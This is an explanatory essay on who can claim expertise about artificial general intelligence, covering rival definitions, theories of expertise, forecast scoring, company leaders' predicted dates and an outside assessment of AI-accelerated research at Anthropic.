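# Who Counts as an Expert on Artificial General Intelligence?

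## What the question asks, and the ideas needed to answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Several companies say they aim to build it, investors have put enormous sums into it, and governments are trying to plan for it. Most of the people who speak about it with authority got their training by building particular kinds of AI system. The question is whether that training lets them judge when AGI will arrive and how it will work.

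Laypeople can normally recognize expertise by its results: they can see that a surgeon's patients recover or that an engineer's bridges stay up. Nobody has a comparable record with AGI, because people do not agree that any AGI exists. The philosophy paper *What is an expert?* distinguishes performative expertise, the capacity to perform a skill well, from epistemic expertise, the capacity to give strong justifications for claims in a domain. An undisputed performative expert on AGI would be someone who had built one. Epistemic expertise does not require building the thing studied, since astronomers have it about stars. But astronomers can observe stars, while a would-be expert on AGI has to argue from other things, such as today's AI, human minds or the history of earlier technologies.

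In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived. He gave no definition or test. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) states that no test is generally accepted. Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, and by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

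For some years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were set to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces their attempts. At first, the only public definition was one line in OpenAI's charter. A later agreement, according to press reports, equated AGI with systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors, so the judgment would have fallen to accountants. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, which meant someone would have had to decide who belonged on it. In April 2026, Microsoft published new terms under which OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technological progress (Microsoft, 2026). Willison takes this to be the end of the clause. If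 so, the contract no longer requires anyone to determine whether OpenAI has achieved AGI.

### Definitions of AGI, and the experts each would call for

Many definitions of AGI come from the companies building it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) gives this as a reason to expect little agreement, because each company's definition is influenced by what its own model does best. The choice of definition also determines whose knowledge is relevant.

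OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To judge whether a system meets this definition, someone has to know what work an economy contains, what that work is worth and how well people do it, which are things labour economists study. A specialist in neural networks may have a good idea of what the next system will be able to do and still not know how much of a nurse's or a contract lawyer's job that covers.

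*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different standard, the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human cognition that psychologists drew from more than a century of statistical work on mental tests. The list has ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and each counts for a tenth of the overall score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. On this definition the natural experts are psychometricians, who design and validate mental tests, and one of the paper's many authors is from an institute for applied psychometrics. Hendrycks and colleagues state that they are measuring human-level AI and that their score does not directly predict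 automation, so a system could score 100% without settling the labour economist's question.

A third definition does not measure intelligence against humans. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the theorist Marcus Hutter define intelligence as how well an agent can reach its goals across many kinds of surroundings. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) notes that this fits well with reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Under this definition, the experts would be theorists of learning and decision-making. Knowledge of people would help less, since people are only one kind of agent. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that a standard built on human abilities is not really general, because human abilities are specialised. Hendrycks and colleagues,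 by contrast, base their definition on humans because they see humans as the only existing example of general intelligence.

AGI may not be the kind of thing that arrives on a date, so a forecast of its arrival means little without a definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a well-known scheme by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which rates a system's performance separately from its generality but allows only two grades of generality, narrow and general. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to the two grades and proposed five, the highest being a system that can do the whole range of human cognitive tasks. If they are right, two forecasters could agree about every future system and still name different years because they picked different grades. Surveys of AI researchers use yet another target, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided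 machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

### Three meanings of "framework"

A common doubt about AI researchers is that each has mastered only a narrow framework, meaning a method or theory developed for a limited class of systems or tasks. But "framework" can mean several things, and how serious the doubt is depends on which meaning is intended.

Sometimes it means a software library such as Keras, which engineers use to build and train neural networks without writing every operation by hand. Someone who knows Keras thoroughly can get a model running, work out why training has stalled and estimate how much computing time a design will need. These skills are useful, but they have no bearing on what general intelligence is or how far off it is.

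It can also mean a family of methods, such as reinforcement learning for games. The designers supply the rules and a score, and the program plays a very large number of games, shifting towards the moves that led to higher scores. People who work on this for years learn which problems the method can solve, how it goes wrong (a program may find a way to score that its designers never intended) and how much extra computing power improves the results. What they learn is evidence about whether this family of methods could lead to AGI. It is much weaker evidence about other families, and weaker still about the field as a whole. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, says that a researcher can publish by specialising in one type of algorithm without being good at thinking about broad trends or giving them sensible probabilities.

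Then there are theories of intelligence, such as the one Legg and Hutter's definition belongs to. François Chollet, a former Google researcher, holds another. Il Giornale's *Tutti aspettano l’AGI, ma nessuno sa davvero cos’è* summarises his view of AGI as a machine that learns new things about as efficiently as a person does, above all when it meets problems it has never seen. Anyone who masters such a theory learns what to look for and which successes to discount. On Chollet's view, a high mark on a test means less if the system practised on thousands of similar questions. These theories at least address the right subject, but nobody can check them against a system that everyone agrees is AGI, so rival theories can persist for a long time.

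Chollet also created the Keras library. His skill with Keras is a separate accomplishment from his theory of intelligence, and an engineer who uses Keras every day gains skill with the library but not a theory of intelligence.

### Dates, mechanisms and decisions

"Expert on AGI" can refer to at least three kinds of judgement, and people slide between them.

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI arrives. A forecaster might put 25% on its arriving by 2032, 50% by 2040, and leave the rest for later dates or never, though people usually quote only the median, 2040. A mechanism judgement is a claim about what kind of system AGI will be and what will produce it, for example that making language models larger will be enough. Someone who thinks current methods cannot produce AGI will normally expect a longer wait, but being right about the mechanism does not guarantee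 being right about the date, or the reverse. A forecaster could extend a trend line to roughly the right year without knowing why the trend holds, or could identify the right method and miss the date by decades, because dates also depend on money, chips, electricity and law.

Forecast dates for AGI can also refer to different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes society. The report comes from the policy research organisation RAND, and language models largely drafted it under the researchers' direction. AI researchers typically forecast when the capability will exist, and economists when the economy will change. So a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045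 may both be right. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take as long, because software spreads so fast, but there may still be a delay.

What society should do about AGI is a separate question. Two officials can accept the same forecast but choose different policies because they weigh security against innovation differently or tolerate different amounts of risk. Knowing how a model works gives nobody special authority on those trade-offs, though it may well give them authority on factual questions, such as whether a proposed safeguard would work. Public arguments about AI often fail to separate these value judgments from the factual questions.

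Definitions and muddled categories explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### Contributory and interactional expertise

Must a person be able to build AI to judge it? The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise that are relevant here. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, and interactional expertise is the ability to discuss the field competently with its practitioners. Contributory experts normally have both. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argue that some people have only interactional expertise, and that their grasp can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. They acquire it through long immersion in the specialists'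 talk.

Their main example is the physics of gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that physicists detect with instruments several kilometres long. Those who design the instruments and do the calculations have contributory expertise. Collins had spent about a decade in their company but, as he recounts in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016), he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven technical questions, and nine other physicists read the answers without names. Seven could not tell which of the two was the physicist, and the other two picked Collins.

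Collins tried again in 2015, after years of looser contact, with eight new questions and more people. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers out of 32. Their fellow specialists averaged 27 and Collins got 25. Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same university department averaged 19, barely ahead of two social scientists with 17. The groups were tiny and Collins was testing his own theory, so the result is at best suggestive, but it counts against the idea that expertise spreads easily to neighbouring subjects. Two social scientists with no background in the area also marked the answers, and they gave every group nearly the same score.

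Interactional expertise also fades. Collins was sure the physicists had got one answer wrong, but after many enquiries he found that he was a decade out of date. He had also lost his sense of whose claims the community took seriously, which he thinks takes years to build and which nobody can look up. An outsider's understanding of AI presumably goes out of date much sooner, because the field moves so fast.

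This distinction counts more people as AI experts than requiring a computer science degree would. An engineer who trains language models has contributory expertise in that work, and a journalist or policy researcher who has spent years talking to such engineers may have interactional expertise in it. The distinction is harder to apply to AGI, because Collins and Evans think that a specialist language depends on a community that carries on the practice, and no community undisputedly builds AGI. People can only have either kind of expertise in present-day AI, and it remains to be seen how much of it applies to AGI.

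### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters can also earn trust by making many predictions that others can check against what happens. A person is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 80% of the things they call 80% likely occur. Calibration alone doesn't show much skill. If half the events in a set happen, someone who answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated but hasn't identified which events are more likely.

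The Brier score is stricter. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better, with 0 perfect and 1 the worst possible. Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 50%, and it happens. The first scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second (0.50 − 1)² = 0.25. If it had not happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.25. Confident mistakes score badly, but a single result proves little about who forecasts better. If events of this type occur one time in ten, the person who keeps saying 10% will occasionally score 0.81 but will average 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, far better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

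AGI is therefore a hard case for anyone who judges forecasters by their track records. Its arrival is one event, or a handful on some definitions, which is too few for a calibration record. Sarma and colleagues likewise argue that AI specialists, whatever they know about the technology, necessarily lack a track record of predicting AGI. Any record a forecaster has comes from other questions, such as elections or test scores, and relying on it requires an argument that skill on those questions transfers to AGI.

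### Five views

People who consider the question tend towards one of five answers. Some think AI researchers are the best judges, because they understand the technology and see its progress first-hand. Others say that nobody is an expert on AGI, because there is no agreed example to study and nobody has a record of predicting one. A third group values forecasting skill above AI knowledge, because they see weighing evidence and probabilities as a separate skill that many brilliant researchers have never practised. A fourth group thinks that only a theory of general intelligence qualifies anyone, because success with narrow systems does not reveal what a general one would need. Finally, some think that laypeople and outsiders can judge as well as specialists, because much of the relevant evidence is public and reasoning from today's AI to AGI takes no insider knowledge.

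## The view that AI researchers are the best judges

People who would leave the question of AGI to AI researchers argue roughly that AGI, if anyone builds it, will come either from methods researchers already know or from new ones meant to overcome the known methods' shortcomings. In their view, researchers know better than anyone what the known methods cannot do and how fast they are improving, and outsiders cannot check technical claims of this kind. They conclude that outsiders should adopt the researchers' judgement instead of forming their own.

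### Why outsiders might have to defer

The claim that AGI will come from known methods or from attempts to get past them is hard to deny, partly because it rules out so little. If language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, turn out to need only more computing power and better training, the people who train them already know a great deal about what will become AGI. If AGI instead needs an idea nobody has had yet, researchers mostly know which ideas have failed. That knowledge helps anyone looking for a new idea but is little help in predicting how long the search will take. How far to trust AI researchers about AGI therefore depends on whether current methods are enough, which is one of the things outsiders wanted to ask them.

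In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues consider AI researchers well placed to make educated guesses, because they are familiar with the technology and how it has developed. But they add that the researchers they surveyed are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect progress. Researchers can also know a limit without knowing how long it will last. An engineer who sees a model lose track of a long task has observed a limit of that model, but can only forecast whether next year's model will have the same trouble. The engineer may have good grounds for that forecast, such as a fix that worked in a small experiment.

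Philosophy gives the most support to the claim that outsiders cannot check what researchers tell them. In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) considers a layman who believes something only because an expert does, with no evidence for the claim itself. The layman may lack the training to gather evidence, the competence to assess it, and even the ability to understand why it counts as evidence. Hardwig believes in relativity this way. He struggled with first-year calculus and suspects that he could never master the case for the theory. He still thinks such a belief is rational, provided the layman has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

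Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. A layman might think of a devastating objection to what an expert says, but only someone with the expert's training could tell that it was devastating. If that is right, a lawyer who reads three papers on neural networks should put little weight on the conclusion he draws, whether it is that neural networks can never reason or that AGI is two years away.

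AGI doesn't fit Hardwig's account very well, though. He counts people as experts because they have carried out sustained, relevant inquiry, whether or not their views are true. He considers their views more reliable than a layman's when such inquiry is both necessary and effective for answering the question. Years of work on training methods are effective for answering some questions, such as whether a new technique reduces a model's errors, but nobody has shown that they help researchers predict when AGI will arrive.

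In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) argues that laypeople also have more to go on than Hardwig allows, so their trust need not be blind. People who can't assess an expert's evidence can still investigate the expert's ability, opportunity to know, and sincerity, just as a juror who did not see a crime can find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. An AI researcher describing how a model behaves in testing has had the opportunity to know. But nobody can yet have observed 2035, so an outsider weighing a claim about that year needs some reason to think that what the researcher sees now is a good guide to it.

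### Is an AI researcher who forecasts the economy trespassing?

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers ran studies and found no such effects. Nathan Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Pauling as an example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks competence. Ballantyne holds that an expert in a field has enough evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser lacks one or both but still holds a confident opinion.

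Trespassing is harder to notice with what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which require evidence or skills from several fields. His example is the question of what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which geologists, palaeontologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Many questions about AGI are hybridized. Whether AI will put a third of accountants out of work by 2032 depends on what models will be able to do, how much of an accountant's job that covers, what clients and regulators will accept, and whether people will buy more accounting once it is cheaper. A machine-learning researcher has evidence and skills relevant to the first of these, but may be a novice on the rest.

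A machine-learning researcher who confidently forecasts economic or social change is usually trespassing, unless the researcher has also learned the relevant economics or worked with people who know it. Even forecasting the date of AGI can be trespassing if AGI is defined in economic terms, as OpenAI defines it.

A researcher could reply that economics has nothing useful to add, because no economist has ever studied a machine that can do everything people do. Ballantyne accepts that some fields, such as astrology, deserve to be ignored, but he thinks outsiders are bad at recognizing which ones. The researcher could also say that the technical evidence settles the matter, because employers will use a machine if it does a job better and more cheaply. Ballantyne doubts that evidence on contested questions is often so conclusive, and specialists do contest this question. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says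 Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes members of a forecasting panel who expect unforeseen bottlenecks to slow AI's effects, including one who remarked that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it".

Ballantyne expects trespassers' most common claim to be that their skills transfer to the new field. Psychologists have found that skills do transfer, but less well the more the new task differs from the old one. In one experiment, schoolboys shot at an underwater target with an air gun. Those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. In another study, historians and high-school students interpreted conflicting documents about a battle in the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, followed by other historians and then the students. People also apply skills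 where they don't belong. When researchers told middle-school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number.

An AI researcher who forecasts unemployment by extrapolating from AI systems' rising test scores may be making a similar mistake. Extrapolation works well on test scores, but the researcher may not know enough about labour markets to see why it could fail there. The researcher also has no record of good economic forecasts to show that the skill has transferred, and we should wait for one before trusting the forecast. Ballantyne compares such people to a classical pianist who claims to play bebop without having studied it.

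The philosophers Levy and Varley are more lenient. In *Mind the guardrails*, they argue that trespassers can appeal to relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they think a justified trespasser must also know how, and to whom, to defer. By that standard, an AI researcher could reasonably forecast job losses after taking seriously what labour economists think and where they disagree.

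Ballantyne doesn't object to researchers investigating other fields, as long as they don't hold confident opinions about them. He also allows conditional claims, such as "if companies can keep expanding their computing power at the present rate until 2030, models will be able to run a month-long software project". The researcher then vouches only for the step from computing power to ability, and others can judge whether the money and electricity will be available. A trespasser also has better grounds for believing an answer if a colleague from the other field tests it and finds it sound.

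Critics of AI researchers can just as easily judge questions outside their own field. An economist who rules out AGI by 2030 because earlier technologies spread slowly is making a judgement about what AI will be able to do, which is the researchers' subject. Almost everyone who forecasts AGI and its effects goes outside their field at some point, so this objection doesn't favour economists over AI researchers. Forecasts that both groups have worked on are preferable, and readers have reason to be less sure of all the others.

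### What laboratory insiders can see

The case for deference is stronger for people who work at the companies that build the most capable models. They test models months before the public sees them, and they know which experiments worked. They have the direct access to events that Goldman's juror would look for in a witness.

The best evidence of how much outsiders miss is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff studied how much Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was using AI to speed up its AI development. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used in training, internal analyses and surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

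Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and they disagreed among themselves. Their main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

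METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and it thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI's help with research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough figure as 80%, which is also highly uncertain. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists human researchers and does little of the important work alone, though there are signs that this will change soon. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

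Some of the acceleration was visible from outside. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 when it released the model Haiku 5.5, and Infobae explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The two figures are well within each other's margin of error. However, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) argues that anyone looking only at released models could have seen a single jump and no lasting change of pace. He adds that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. If people who study AI progress for a living changed their minds after seeing the internal data, it probably contained something they could not have worked out from outside.

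According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. METR regarded these informal polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. For example, if a project's time is split evenly between staff work and waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes only the staff work 12 times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.85.

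In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey at Anthropic for its sample size and question framing, and noted that its own previous research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an outside researcher wanted to know exactly what Anthropic had asked its staff and how long they had spent answering, and wanted senior figures to state their own estimates precisely. If Anthropic's engineers misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work, their impressions of how soon AGI will come deserve some caution too. METR got a more believable answer by combining access to the company's data with skill in measurement, and a company can give that access to outsiders.

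The public still can't check METR's answer. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes a statement from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said explaining the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and help others go faster. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence is open to several interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

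This dependence differs from the kind Hardwig described. His layman lacks the training to check a physicist's claims, but other physicists can check them, and their scrutiny is part of what makes his trust reasonable. Here, even trained researchers at universities and rival companies can't check the claims. The public has to trust METR, which had to trust Anthropic to supply the right data. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic turned down a few of METR's requests. METR has some independence because it takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

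Sarma and colleagues, whose RAND report reviews methods of forecasting AGI, think the leading companies are best placed to track how much of AI research is automated, and that outsiders working from indirect signs would be far less reliable. But they also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Assessments like METR's are one way to combine inside information with independence, if companies allow more of the evidence to be published.

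Even if all the evidence were published, METR's finding would not be a forecast of AGI. It concerns well-specified tasks, where a test can show whether the answer is right, and METR warns that progress on these may overstate progress in general. METR also says it may be underestimating the acceleration, since some growth rates have risen recently and the index has at times lagged behind models' real-world impact. To turn a doubled rate of progress into a date, a forecaster still has to estimate how much more progress AGI requires and whether the new rate will last.

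### Optimism, money and company leaders' dates

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* starts from the premise that people who expect AI to progress quickly are more likely to go into AI. A person's forecast depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism. If optimists are more likely to enter the field, its members will on average predict faster progress than equally well-informed people chosen at random. The same bias should arise again when some of them choose to work on AGI in particular.

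AI Impacts looked for this pattern in a collection of published predictions. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that area. The samples were small, with only 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers since 2000. AI Impacts acknowledges that the AGI researchers might have known more, and treats two decades as a rough upper limit on the bias.

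The collection predates today's language models, and selection may work differently now. Many people enter AI because it pays well, whatever they think about AGI. But someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to join a company founded to build it, so the effect could be stronger inside those companies than in the field as a whole. Experts have also sometimes expected progress to be slower than it was. According to Gizmodo, experts in 2022 expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and it did so in July 2025.

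A simpler reason for doubt is that investors will pay more for a company's shares if they believe that AGI is near and that the company will build it. During METR's assessment, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, in what KSL says could be the largest such sale ever. Company leaders have been announcing early dates for AGI for some time. The table below includes statements by Elon Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, which Gizmodo collected. It also includes more recent statements by two founders of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis (reported by the Free Press Journal in October 2026) and Shane Legg (reported by Digg in November).

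| Who | When | What they expect | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 |
| Dario Amodei | January 2025 | AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman | Early 2025 | AGI, "probably" | End of President Trump's term (January 2029) |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
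| Shane Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", able to do the cognitive tasks people typically can | Before 2028 (65% likely, provisionally) |

Musk's deadline has passed without any agreement that AI met it. Hassabis and Legg disagree less than their dates suggest, because Hassabis sets a higher standard for AGI. He has proposed testing whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Most people couldn't do that, so a system could reach Legg's minimal AGI well before it met Hassabis's standard.

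Wider groups of experts have been more cautious. In 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes computer scientists, economists and people from industry, gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, Gizmodo reports. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the largest survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047.

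These forecasts are about different events, so the gap between them is hard to measure. An AI that matched most people at most cognitive tasks would count as AGI for Legg but might not cure cancer. The panel also answered before nearly all of the acceleration that METR measured, and some panelists might give a higher figure today. Still, 23% is well below "probably". Company leaders may predict earlier dates because they have something to sell or because they know something others don't, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which.

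### What a motive to exaggerate proves

A motive to exaggerate makes a claim weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030, and then a company leader announces that it will arrive by then. If leaders would say this 95% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, the outsider's estimate should rise only to about 34%. If the speaker had nothing to gain, and would say it 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, the estimate should rise to about 63%. The estimate should rise in both cases, so people who become more sceptical about AGI because a chief executive predicts it are making a mistake, unless they think executives are more likely to predict it when it is far off.

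Companies can also have reasons to play down their progress. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of automating AI research, and METR compared it with a private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models at the time was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". According to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research, while in the private version it gave a central estimate just below double and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. If these accounts are right, anyone who discounted Anthropic's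 public statement as sales talk would have ended up further from the truth.

Money does not explain every prediction that AGI will arrive soon. In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, a strange request if he only wants to impress investors, though it also advertises how powerful his products are. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, neither of whom runs a company that sells AI, signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Gizmodo counts them among the experts who think superintelligence could come soon and are unhappy about that.

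Insiders also disagree with one another. Gizmodo reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", and RAND's researchers found wide disagreement even among colleagues looking at the same data. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that everyone in the industry is repeating a sales pitch, because if money and optimism determined insiders' beliefs, people in the same company should mostly agree.

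But the same disagreement weakens the case for deferring to them, because an outsider who decides to believe the insiders still has to decide which ones. Hardwig says that a patient whose doctors disagree should still not diagnose himself, and that is good advice for many questions about AI. The patient at least knows who the doctors are, because medicine has ways of establishing who can treat the sick. Hardwig concedes that people with no way of finding out who the experts are cannot rationally defer to anyone. Outsiders can find out who knows how to train a language model, but it is much less clear how they could find out who knows when AGI will arrive, or whether anybody does.

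## The view that nobody is an expert on AGI

Some people think that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, however much they know about AI. They accept that AI researchers are experts on training models, but deny that this experience, or any other, makes people good at forecasting AGI. If they are right, outsiders have no expert to believe about when AGI will arrive. Psychologists have spent decades working out which tasks people get better at with experience, and their findings offer a way to test this view without first settling any arguments about AI.

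### When experience makes people good judges

Psychologists who studied decision-making kept finding that experts made flawed decisions, while those who studied thinking and memory found that experts outperformed novices at almost everything. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the two groups had studied different kinds of work. The first had looked mainly at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and the second at people such as physicists, whose subject matter stays much the same. In Shanteau's theory, competence requires a suitable task as well as the right knowledge and character.

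Two psychologists from opposing camps, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, later agreed on what makes a task suitable for expertise. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgements go wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions are often right. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't, as they explain in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

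Kahneman and Klein think of skilled intuition as recognition. An expert notices a cue and recalls the answer from memory. This works only if the situation contains valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next, and the expert can learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses who care for sick newborns have both. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Share traders have no valid cues to learn, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that reliably predicted it. Kahneman and Klein take much the same view of long-range political forecasting, where Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better than newspaper readers.

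Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform. Livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts did well, and stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe that most professionals have it. They also found that confidence is a poor guide to where someone's skill ends, because a mistaken intuition feels like a correct one. An AI researcher could therefore be very good at predicting whether a training run will succeed, have no skill at predicting AGI, and feel equally sure about both.

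### Which conditions AGI forecasts meet

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used this research to list ten task features that help or hurt experts. They found that only one, the general expectation of some errors, clearly favours people who forecast AI. The four features that matter most are regular patterns, repeated trials, quick feedback and problems that people can break into parts.

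Computing power has grown fairly steadily for decades, and AI test scores often follow trends, but nobody knows how these trends relate to AGI. The nurse's cue is valid because babies who looked like that have usually turned out to be ill. Nobody has ever seen a system with a certain score turn out to be two years away from AGI. How hard the work feels is an even worse cue. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that companies pay researchers to do whatever is difficult at the time, so their jobs will feel difficult until AGI is built. He also estimates that a single graduate student can do in a week what the whole field could barely do about five years earlier.

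Forecasters can't learn to predict AGI through repeated trials, because it will arrive only once or, at most, a few times. A nurse, by contrast, may see hundreds of sick babies. Forecasters can practise on other technologies or on smaller questions about AI, but those are different tasks.

Feedback on AGI forecasts is also extremely slow. Someone who predicted in 2005 that AGI would arrive in 2045 has learned almost nothing about how good that prediction was, while a forecast of 2015 took ten years to produce a single result, which was that it was wrong. The feedback may also be unclear when it comes, since Jensen Huang can declare that AGI has arrived and others can dispute it.

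Forecasters can help themselves most by breaking the problem into parts. They can ask separately how much computing power companies will buy, how quickly training methods will improve, and how much computing power and improvement in methods AGI needs. Forecasters can learn from new evidence on the first two questions each year, but they get none on the third, where an error can ruin the whole estimate.

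Armstrong and Sotala explain why that third part is so hard by separating grind from insight. Grind is progress that comes from money and hard work, and people predict it tolerably well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but seldom extremely late. Insight means new ideas, and hardly anyone can predict when those will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that nobody had proved when they wrote in 2012. Its age suggested that a proof was not imminent, but they saw no good way to predict much more than that. Mathematicians at least knew what they were trying to prove, whereas if AGI requires new insights, nobody knows what they are or how many it needs. People who forecast AGI from computing power alone assume that it needs none, and Armstrong and Sotala found that they often gave no argument for this.

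These conditions apply to intuition, but a forecast can also rest on explicit calculation. When forecasters publish a model, other people can check its assumptions. The psychological research is therefore a strong reason to doubt a researcher who simply feels that AGI is ten years away, but a much weaker reason to doubt one who shows how they reached that figure.

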